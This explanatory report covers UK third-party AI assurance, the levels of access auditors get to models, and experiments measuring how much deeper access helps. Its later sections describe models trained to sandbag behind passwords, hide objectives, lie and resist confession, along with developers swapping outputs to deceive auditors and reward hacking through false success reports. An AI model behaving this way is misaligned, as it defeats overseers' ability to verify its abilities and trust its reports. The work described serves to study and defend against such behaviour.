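# Access to information about new AI models as a limit on third-party auditing and assurance

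## What is third-party AI assurance, and who says that lack of information limits it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. This definition comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or buy such systems. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, uses nearly the same wording. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where someone who had no part in preparing a company's published accounts has to check them because investors and lenders rely on them.

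An assessor gathers evidence (test results, performance data, and documents about the AI system's design and management), compares it with a benchmark such as a technical standard or a legal rule, and reports the outcome to the people who need it, sometimes as a certificate. The comparison and the report can cover only what the assessor was able to see.

The DRCF, a forum through which UK regulators coordinate their work on digital matters, notes that people also call assurance "AI auditing" or "assessment". When Houghton and King (2024), in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, asked 1,347 UK business leaders about the words audit, assessment and assurance, half said that they differed in meaning. Respondents tended to see an audit as a formal check that comes from outside, and testing as continuing work that a company can do for itself. Following that usage, an audit is one form of assurance, a formal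 examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion. An evaluation is narrower. It is a set of tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network. Auditors may use evaluations as evidence, but they may also look into matters that no test of the model would reveal, such as who in the company has the authority to stop a release.

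Financial auditing also shows what "third-party" means. A check of a company's books by its own finance staff is first-party. A check by a bank considering a loan to the company is second-party, because the bank has a stake in the company as a lender. A check by an outside audit firm, which neither runs the company nor lends to it, is third-party. In AI, the first party is usually the developer, which trains the model. The second party is usually the deployer, which uses a model, often someone else's, in its own product or work. A third-party assessor has neither built the system nor uses it; the government's guidance refers to independence and to having "no user interest" in the thing being examined. An assessor can be independent in this sense and still take a fee from the company under audit, which usually chooses and pays the assessor in AI, as in accounting.

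The guidance illustrates such an assessor's work with the case of a growing company that has built an AI system to sift job applications and wants to know whether it is biased. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, asks for data and access to the system, and measures which candidates the system lets through. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. Because where people live can correlate with their ethnicity, age or disability, this may amount to discrimination, and the auditor helps the developers correct it. Without the data, the auditor could still submit invented applications and see the decisions, and might, with luck, notice something odd, but could not say how the system had treated the real applicants.

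Economists call this imbalance an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other doesn't know and can't easily find out. The seller of a used car, for example, may know about an accident that the buyer can't detect from the paintwork. An AI developer has chosen the training data, written the code and seen some internal tests fail, while an outsider has only the finished product and whatever the developer publishes. Auditors of accounts start from a similar position, but UK company law gives them a right to see the books, and third-party AI assessors have no such general right. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models before release, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their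 goodwill.

Some specialists include access in the definition of auditing for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Under that definition, an outside check without such access would not be an audit, though it might still be useful.

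### The government's argument of November 2024

The best-known official statement of the claim that missing information limits the supply of third-party assurance is in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in November 2024. The document is as much about industrial policy as safety policy. DSIT wanted to know how large the UK's assurance market was and what kept it from growing. It found that demand was limited because buyers knew little about AI risks or assurance, that supply was limited by "a lack of quality infrastructure and limited access to information about emerging AI models", and that confusion over terms and frameworks between sectors and countries was a further obstacle.

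To build a test for a certain kind of model, or a service around that test, a supplier has to understand how developers make such models. DSIT describes this as access to the "production process" and holds that suppliers without it lack the right inputs for their tools. Developers already have this access because they make the models themselves, and they know which risks arose during development. DSIT suggests that this may help to explain why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in the country.

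DSIT estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Of these, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that offer assurance alongside other business, 84 are specialists and 33 are adopters of AI that do the work in-house. Together they employ an estimated 12,572 people and contribute £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought in. The specialists, most of them very small or medium-sized, account for £0.36 billion of this. The number of specialists had grown quickly from the 17 found by a 2023 government study.

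DSIT does not say how many of the 225 developers assess other companies' systems and how many work only on their own, so 524 is not a count of third-party assessors. DSIT also left out non-profits, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services, although it acknowledges that they play an important role. The "AI developers" category is broad, and the few companies that train frontier models can only be a small part of it.

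DSIT gives several reasons to involve third parties, even though developers know the most about their systems and already supply most assurance. Developers may lack some of the expertise that good assurance requires, such as ethics, law and sociology. They may also tolerate more or less risk than the people who use their products, which can lead them to spend too little or too much on checking. Members of the public told DSIT's researchers that who does the checking matters as much as how it is done, and that they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits at stake.

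The argument is that users value independent checks, but independent assessors cannot produce suitable tools without access to models and cooperation from developers. Good third-party assurance therefore stays scarce, and DSIT fears that users may then lose confidence in AI assurance as a whole.

### What the evidence covers

DSIT drew on four pieces of research, which support different parts of this chain. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), by Thinks Insight & Strategy, supports the part about public trust. In that study, 35 people each took part in two online focus groups, a week apart. None had heard the phrase "AI assurance" before, but they understood the idea from car safety tests and school inspections, and they wanted an independent, expert body to do the work. One asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". They also admitted that they rarely look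 into such checks. They unlock their phones by face recognition without asking who tested it, and several said that no amount of testing would get them into a self-driving car until many others had used one. The preference for independence seems real, but people may express it on reflection more than they act on it when they buy things, and the sample is too small to show how common it is. A larger survey for 2024/25 by NatCen, a British social research organisation, found 58% in favour of an independent regulator for AI. That is consistent with the focus groups, though a regulator is different from a paid auditor.

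The survey of 1,347 business leaders across seven industries, and the 30 interviews that went with it, hardly address access to information. Houghton and King were studying which terms leaders in finance, recruitment, self-driving vehicles and other fields use and understand. Their most telling finding, which concerns demand, is that only 44% of the leaders felt comfortable showing that their organisation's AI systems comply with UK rules. The reason most often cited for not feeling comfortable was a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach.

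The consultancy Frontier Economics carried out the economic analysis. Its summary, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, lists four barriers in the market: information asymmetries, positive externalities (the benefits of a check go partly to people who did not pay for it), uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. The consultancy identified them from the characteristics of the market and from economic theory. It also interviewed stakeholders, who suggested that supply lags behind possible demand. DSIT's report does not count audits that failed, or never began, because a developer withheld something. The assurance providers that DSIT cites, by way of the DRCF's study, ask for technical standards and clearer definitions.

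The argument that a lack of information limits assessors is still a plausible inference from how they work, but a lack of money, skills or demand may limit them more.

DSIT also names a lack of quality infrastructure as a limit. Quality infrastructure is the system of standards, measurement, testing, certification and accreditation that shows whether checks can be relied on. When DSIT wrote, no such system was in place to show that the assurance products on sale could find and reduce the harms of AI. An assessor needs information to reach a sound conclusion, even with a recognised certificate, and quality infrastructure gives other people reason to rely on that conclusion. Without an agreed standard, an assessor with full access still produces what the government's introductory guidance would call "advice, not assurance".

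### The roadmap's four barriers

Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which deals only with outside assessors, listed four barriers to the quality and growth of their market: quality, skills, information access and innovation. *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a ministerial statement to Parliament, put the market's possible value at up to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the obstacles to wider adoption of AI disappear. DSIT's 2024 projection, based on recent growth, was £6.53 billion. The roadmap's foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies, while its introduction gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms and does not reconcile the two. The roadmap also states that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

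On quality, the roadmap repeats that buyers cannot easily judge the assurance services they are getting. Of three possible remedies, the government chose to start with a recognised profession of assessors and leave certifying processes and accrediting firms for later. On skills, the roadmap says that firms struggle to hire people who combine machine learning, law and governance, and that the industry has not yet worked out which combination it needs.

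The remaining two barriers, information access and innovation, both involve missing information. By information access, the roadmap means an assessor's access to information about the particular system being examined. Under innovation, it uses the phrase "information asymmetry" for a different problem: assessors need some insight into how developers are building the next generation of models if they are to have methods ready. The 2024 argument about tools was mostly about this second problem. The distinction matters for remedies, because a client could open all its files for one audit and the profession would still know little about future models. The innovation barrier is also partly financial. The government found that market incentives for investment were weak and promised an £11 million fund.

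The roadmap gives three reasons why a firm may not share what an assessor needs for an individual audit. The firm may want to protect commercial secrets, such as its training data. It may put delivering its product ahead of the audit. Or it may not realise that its system carries risks, and so see little reason to share information. The last two look more like inattention than refusal, so a promise of confidentiality would not fix them. The roadmap adds that a firm that does not know what an assessor needs may fear sharing too much and exposing its system to attack. Some firms may also have no established way of recording information about their systems, so they have little to share even if they are willing.

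All of this concerns firms that have already engaged an assessor, and many of them will be deployers that never had access to the internals of the model they use. As a modest first response, the government asked a planned consortium to map what information each type of assurance service requires, as groundwork for guidelines that would settle expectations before an audit begins. The consortium started work in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The map is among its first-year tasks, according to the trade association techUK in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Until the map exists, a firm that wants to cooperate has to guess how much information to share, and assessors have to negotiate this with each client.

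## What does an assessor need to know to reach a conclusion?

The consortium's map of information needs has a starting point. In the roadmap, the UK government listed five kinds of information that assessors need about an AI system:

- requirements, meaning what the system is for and the limits of its intended use
- inputs and outputs, such as training data and the answers that the system gives
- the algorithm that generated the model, and the model's parameters
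- oversight and change management, meaning how the firm monitors the system after release and updates or repairs it
- documents on how the firm manages and governs the system

The government added that some services need full access to the system's inner workings, while others need only the relevant documents. It did not do the harder work of matching the five kinds of information to the conclusions they support. The auditor in the hiring example needed the applicants' data but probably not the minutes of board meetings. An assessor checking whether a company followed its own rules for releasing a model needs the minutes but may not need access to the model.

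### What each kind of information shows

Most outside checks begin with the model's outputs. An assessor with black-box access sends the model standard sets of questions, or tries to trick it into misbehaving, and reads the answers. These tests can prove that the model can produce harmful answers but not that it can't, because the assessor tries only a tiny share of an almost unlimited number of possible requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) states that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

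A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available model, under 20 settings that affect the randomness of its answers. A verdict based on one answer differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of the prompts.

An assessor learns more from a model's outputs if the developer also supplies other versions of the model, such as checkpoints from different stages of training, a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests, or the released version with its safety filters off. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that this text can help an assessor tell a model that won't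 do something from one that can't.

Internal signals can show an assessor more than a model's replies do. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. An assessor with black-box access sees only the pick, while grey-box access may include the probabilities. Suppose a model has a one in 5,000 chance of opening its reply to a dangerous request with the word "Sure". An assessor who sees only the replies would probably need thousands of attempts to observe this, but one who sees the probabilities can read off the chance after a single attempt.

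A model's weights are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. An assessor who can compute with the weights has white-box access. The assessor can then calculate which change to a request pushes the model most strongly towards a bad answer, and repeat the step until the model gives one, instead of guessing which requests might make it fail. The assessor can alter the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer, to bring out behaviour that is hard to trigger with words. The assessor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples. Safety training sometimes hides harmful abilities without removing them, and a small amount of fine-tuning can bring them back.

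White-box access can also give evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An assessor who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only compare many pairs of answers with black-box access, but with white-box access can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to adapt its answers to, though a poor classifier could miss a trace that is there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a settled academic view that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and experiments have begun to measure how much more.

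Training data and code show how a model came to behave as it does. Researchers who examined widely used datasets have found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An assessor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from a narrow group knows which biases to look for. Access to the code also saves time, because a fine-tuning set-up can take a developer weeks or months to get right, and an assessor without the code has to start from scratch.

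*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) lists checks that an auditor can make using a company's records of a model's development. The auditor can trace a worrying output back through the data records to its source, check the training code's change history for undocumented changes, and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the company released the same model it tested. The paper is about a company's own auditors, but an outside auditor would need the same records.

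Internal test results show what the developer knew, and when. An assessor can use them to focus on what the developer has not tested, repeat some of the tests, and check whether the developer published only favourable results. Full transcripts are more useful than scores because they can help an assessor tell whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects a weak model or a weak test. Even a description of methods can support a narrow conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities and made recommendations based on the documentation alone.

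Logs of internal use matter because a developer runs many models besides its public product, including unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the best-behaved system and overlooking a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Usage logs, incident reports and records of computing use can show which systems exist, who uses them, and any undisclosed large training runs.

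Governance records, such as board minutes, release checklists and notes of who raised which concern, show how a company made its decisions. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for a release that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern. But documents mainly show how a procedure should work. To learn whether people follow it, an assessor has to talk to staff, watch them work and read reports of what went wrong. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures. Interviews also help an assessor judge the documents by showing who wrote them and under what pressure. The roadmap's list does not include conversations with staff.

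### Three ways to grade access

Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added two of their own. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a developer made and runs a model, including its code, data, documentation and internal test results. They treat it separately because an assessor can have all of a model's weights and know nothing about its training. "De facto white-box" access lets an assessor run any computation on a model without being able to copy it.

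Charnock and colleagues count time and background information as well as access to the model. They set out three levels for assessors who test for dangerous capabilities:

- AL1 gives black-box access to several versions, including a helpful-only one, along with the chain of thought and the option of turning off the filters. The developer also provides basic information, such as the topics it excluded from the training data and its own statements about its internal tests. The assessor has at least 20 business days.
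- AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of the safety filters and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests, with the same minimum time.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports with transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data, over more than 20 business days.

They argue that an assessor with three weeks or less usually finds only obvious weaknesses, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, remains very hard to find from outputs even if the assessor has the whole training dataset. In some cases, more of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, access to word probabilities reduces the number of samples an assessor needs, which saves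 time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far other people can rely on an audit's conclusion. Each level requires more access than the one below.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Example of a conclusion | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
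| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff across several teams | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process, decision or relevant person | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
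| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, sites at short notice | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The paper estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but describes these figures as very uncertain. In January 2026 it treated AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

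These labels are easy to misread in audit reports. AL2 refers to what a developer gave an assessor, whereas AAL-2 refers to how much confidence the conclusion deserves. "Grey-box" also has no fixed meaning. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning beyond grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most fine-tuning as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as black-box access but includes logits (the raw scores behind the word probabilities), which its glossary lists under grey-box. A plain list of what the assessor could see and do would be more useful than any of these terms.

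### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have long distinguished between two strengths of conclusion, neither of which amounts to certainty. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard, applies the distinction to assurance work beyond company accounts. In a reasonable assurance engagement, according to the *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009), the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for instance "the company followed its release procedure". In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing we saw suggests that the company did not follow its release procedure".

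Drawing on the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, Gomez and colleagues state that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access, below which an auditor can offer only limited assurance. This is because an auditor can reduce the risk of error only in the part they can inspect. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a company followed its procedure when it released twelve models, and the company provides the records of three that it chose itself. The auditor would learn nothing from them about the other nine. Choosing the three at random would help, but if the company broke its procedure in two of the twelve releases, the auditor would still miss both more than half the time. More money, time or skill would not solve this without access to more of the records.

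*Frontier AI Auditing* matches reasonable assurance to AAL-2 and limited assurance to AAL-1. It acknowledges that some standards in other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. If a company refuses access without good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, citing financial auditing standards as a precedent.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. For example, a developer might claim that a new model refuses requests to write malicious software, that without its safeguards it could not break into a well-defended network on its own, and that its training did not reward deception.

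The claim about refusal is the easiest to check from outside. The assessor sends requests for malicious software and counts how often the model complies. If the model complies with a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it refuses all of *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. An assessor who sees the model refuse all 300 requests can therefore be 95% confident that it complies with less than about 1% of such requests, because a rate of 1% or higher would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

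If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Public test sets are too small to test the stricter limits on failure rates. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 73% chance of passing them all. The largest of the eight sets reviewed in the paper has 2,100 prompts, but testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A failure rate that sounds low can still matter at scale. If users made a million requests for malware a year, a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 malicious programs.

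The limit holds only for requests like those in the sample. If the assessor sent 300 blunt requests in English, the result would reveal little about users who disguise their purpose, spread a request over several messages or write in another language. Also, 300 rewordings of the same ten requests are not 300 independent trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing evaluation methods, reports no errors in 20 cases and an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate, but states that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of case outside the sample.

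Published figures often leave out what a reader needs to judge them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers and finds that they counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Readers cannot assess a reported 0% without knowing the number of trials.

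To support the claim about refusal, the assessor needs black-box access to the model as released, with its filters on, and enough queries to test the limit in question. The assessor also needs evidence of what people really ask, such as a sample of requests with personal details removed, which usually only the developer or deployer has. Someone has to mark the answers reliably, because if the marker misses one failure in ten, a limit of 1% becomes 1.1%. The company has to say when it changes the model or its filters, since the result applies to one configuration. All this would support a conclusion about ordinary use, but a determined attacker keeps searching for a request that works instead of picking requests at random. A claim about attackers therefore needs skilled people trying to break the safeguards, and a report of how long they tried.

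Black-box access to the released model is not enough to support a claim that the model could not break into a network, because a refusal looks much like an inability. The assessor needs a helpful-only version, with the filters off, that is as close as possible to the release version. The model should have the tools a real attacker would give it, and the assessor should be able to fine-tune it on similar tasks. The assessor also needs the developer's own test results, particularly any that suggest the model could break in. The assessor has to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The chain of thought or the activations may show signs of it.

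The rule of three helps less here, because 300 failed attempts let the assessor put a limit on the model's success rate only with that prompt, those tools and that amount of time. Someone else might do better with a different method. Testing the easier steps that a break-in requires also helps, because a model that cannot manage those even with the best available help is unlikely to manage the whole. With this evidence, an assessor could conclude that the model lacked the ability under the best methods known on a given date. The date matters because a better method may appear a month later.

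The claim about deception concerns the model's history. Developers do much of the later training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Suppose the task is to repair software and the scoring program checks only whether the model reports success. The model can then earn full marks by lying, although nobody intended it to.

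Testing the finished model cannot settle whether its training rewarded lying. A model may behave honestly even if its training sometimes did, or it may lie for another reason, such as habits picked up from human writing. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a similar but broader argument about behavioural tests. The assessor would need the scoring programs, the instructions to human raters, and the history of changes to both. They would also need records complete enough to show that no stage of training is missing, the developer's reports of models that cheated their scoring, and conversations with the engineers who ran the training.

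The assessor would also need a random sample of scored attempts. If they found no deception in 3,000 high-scoring attempts, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all high-scoring attempts were deceptive, provided that they would have recognised any deception in the sample. Among ten million such attempts, there could still be almost 10,000 deceptive ones that were rewarded. The assessor could therefore support the statement that rewarded deception was rare and that no scoring rule was designed to encourage it, but not the claim that it never happened.

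Under the scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor at AAL-1 would have to take the developer's word about its training. At AAL-2, the auditor would see samples of the training logs, on the assumption that the company was not actively deceiving anyone. Charnock and colleagues, who were concerned with tests of dangerous capabilities, include the training data in their AL3 list but not the scoring programs, so an assessor with everything on that list would still have to ask for the scoring programs separately.

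## How much more does an audit find with deeper access?

Researchers can measure how much deeper access helps an audit only when they already know what the audit should find. They take a model with a known property, such as a bias, a tendency to lie or a goal that they planted themselves, let auditors examine it with more or less access, and compare the results. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results.

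### Access, queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the auditor's view into the model, number of queries, and computing power. They tested these in combination to see whether more of one makes up for less of another.

The auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers. A larger probe represents an auditor with more computing power. A neural network works in stages called layers, and each layer passes its outputs, called activations, to the next. With the least access, the probe receives only the model's answers. With more, it also receives the raw scores or word probabilities behind the answers, then the activations of the layer nearest the output, then those of earlier layers.

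For yes-or-no verdicts, Goyal and colleagues report a measure called AUROC. Suppose an auditor gives every reply a score for how likely it is to be a lie. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked lie gets a higher score than a randomly picked honest reply. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means every lie scores higher than every honest reply. At 0.9, the honest reply would get the higher score in about a tenth of such pairs.

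One of the three tasks was to measure bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that output yes or no, on synthetic data, and adjusted the training so that only some treated two groups of people alike. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of yes answers using 4 to 100 queries. If a classifier outputs yes for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.20. Seeing the internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

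This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. The difficulty is collecting enough of them. If an auditor simply counted the answers for 50 people in each group, about half of whom got a yes, the estimated gap would have a typical error of about 0.10 from chance alone. With 5,000 people in each group, the typical error would be about 0.01.

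*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that changes a model's activations for a chosen concept and checks whether its decisions change too. This test often showed substantial bias where a conventional test of inputs and outputs showed little. Altering the inputs in a different way then revealed the same bias, so an auditor with black-box access could have found it, but would have had to know to alter the inputs that way.

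In another task in the study by Goyal and colleagues, the developer cheats. When the auditor submits a case, the developer secretly runs the model on a similar case that gets the opposite answer and reports that result instead. A lender under audit might do this to hide a loan refusal. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute case so that the model was about as confident in the false answer as in the true one.

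An auditor who saw only the answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it made and however large the probe was, because a "yes" looks the same whichever case produced it. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the last layer's activations added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps more traces of which case the model received. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with very few queries or tiny probes. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

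Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers of activations is harder for a developer than faking one answer. An assessor who runs the model directly, on a machine the developer can't interfere with, does not need to detect a swap.

The remaining task, detecting lies, used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The lies came from an existing collection called Liars' Bench. In the set that the researchers used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and an instruction that the auditor can't see tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it would otherwise have got right.

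The auditor reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts to learn from and no access to the model's internal layers. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it reached 0.92, so adding one layer helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Almost all the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less.

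The benefit also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. If a regulator based access requirements on experiments with Gemma, auditors of Mistral would probably get too little access.

These scores depend on the probes being trained on the same kind of lie they are tested on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. On one unfamiliar kind, in which the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access or more data sometimes made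 the results worse. The probes may have learned to detect traces of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. This matters for real audits because an assessor does not know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

The results are a minimum for what each combination of resources can achieve, since a better method might get more out of the same access. "Deeper access" in these experiments means only access to more layers. Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning the model or reading its training data or the developer's documents.

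### Searching for something hidden

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. An assessor of a new model often has to find out what, if anything, is wrong. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and other groups try to find it.

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model requests and receive replies through an API.

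This auditing game is the most quoted evidence for deeper access, but it involved only four teams. Only one of them had black-box access, and it may have failed for another reason, such as less experience or bad luck. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data helped, and these are very different things to ask a developer for.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI investigator that played the same game. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for reading the model's internals, but it found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixated on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The investigators' access stayed the same, so the improvement came from making more attempts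 and pooling the results.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute with outside partners, in which investigators tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but were not allowed to train the models. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag.

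With another 80 person-hours and the added ability to fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would get two or three right on average, so neither result suggests that outsiders can reliably detect sandbagging. The black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Examining the activations worked better, but the odd habits caused false alarms.

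Fine-tuning was much more useful for measuring a model's full ability. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it did not show which models were. But an assessor deciding whether a model could break into a network mainly needs to know its full ability, and can measure that without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-based sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

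### When black-box methods do as well

The largest comparison of tools is by Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in a research fellowship that it runs. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

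With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- having the model continue a piece of raw text, outside any conversation (58.0%)
- having the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%)
- prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it carry on (51.6%)

These figures come from versions in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies together. Without this help, the investigator did no better with the same techniques than with chat, and it never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

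Tools that read or changed the model's activations gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat. One model only praised Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, and none of the white-box tools helped uncover this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This let the investigator find the hidden behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

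In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with models they had trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender or a coded instruction. Prefilling the model's response and having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools also helped, but less, possibly because a model can refuse a question without recalling the secret internally, which would leave nothing in its activations to read.

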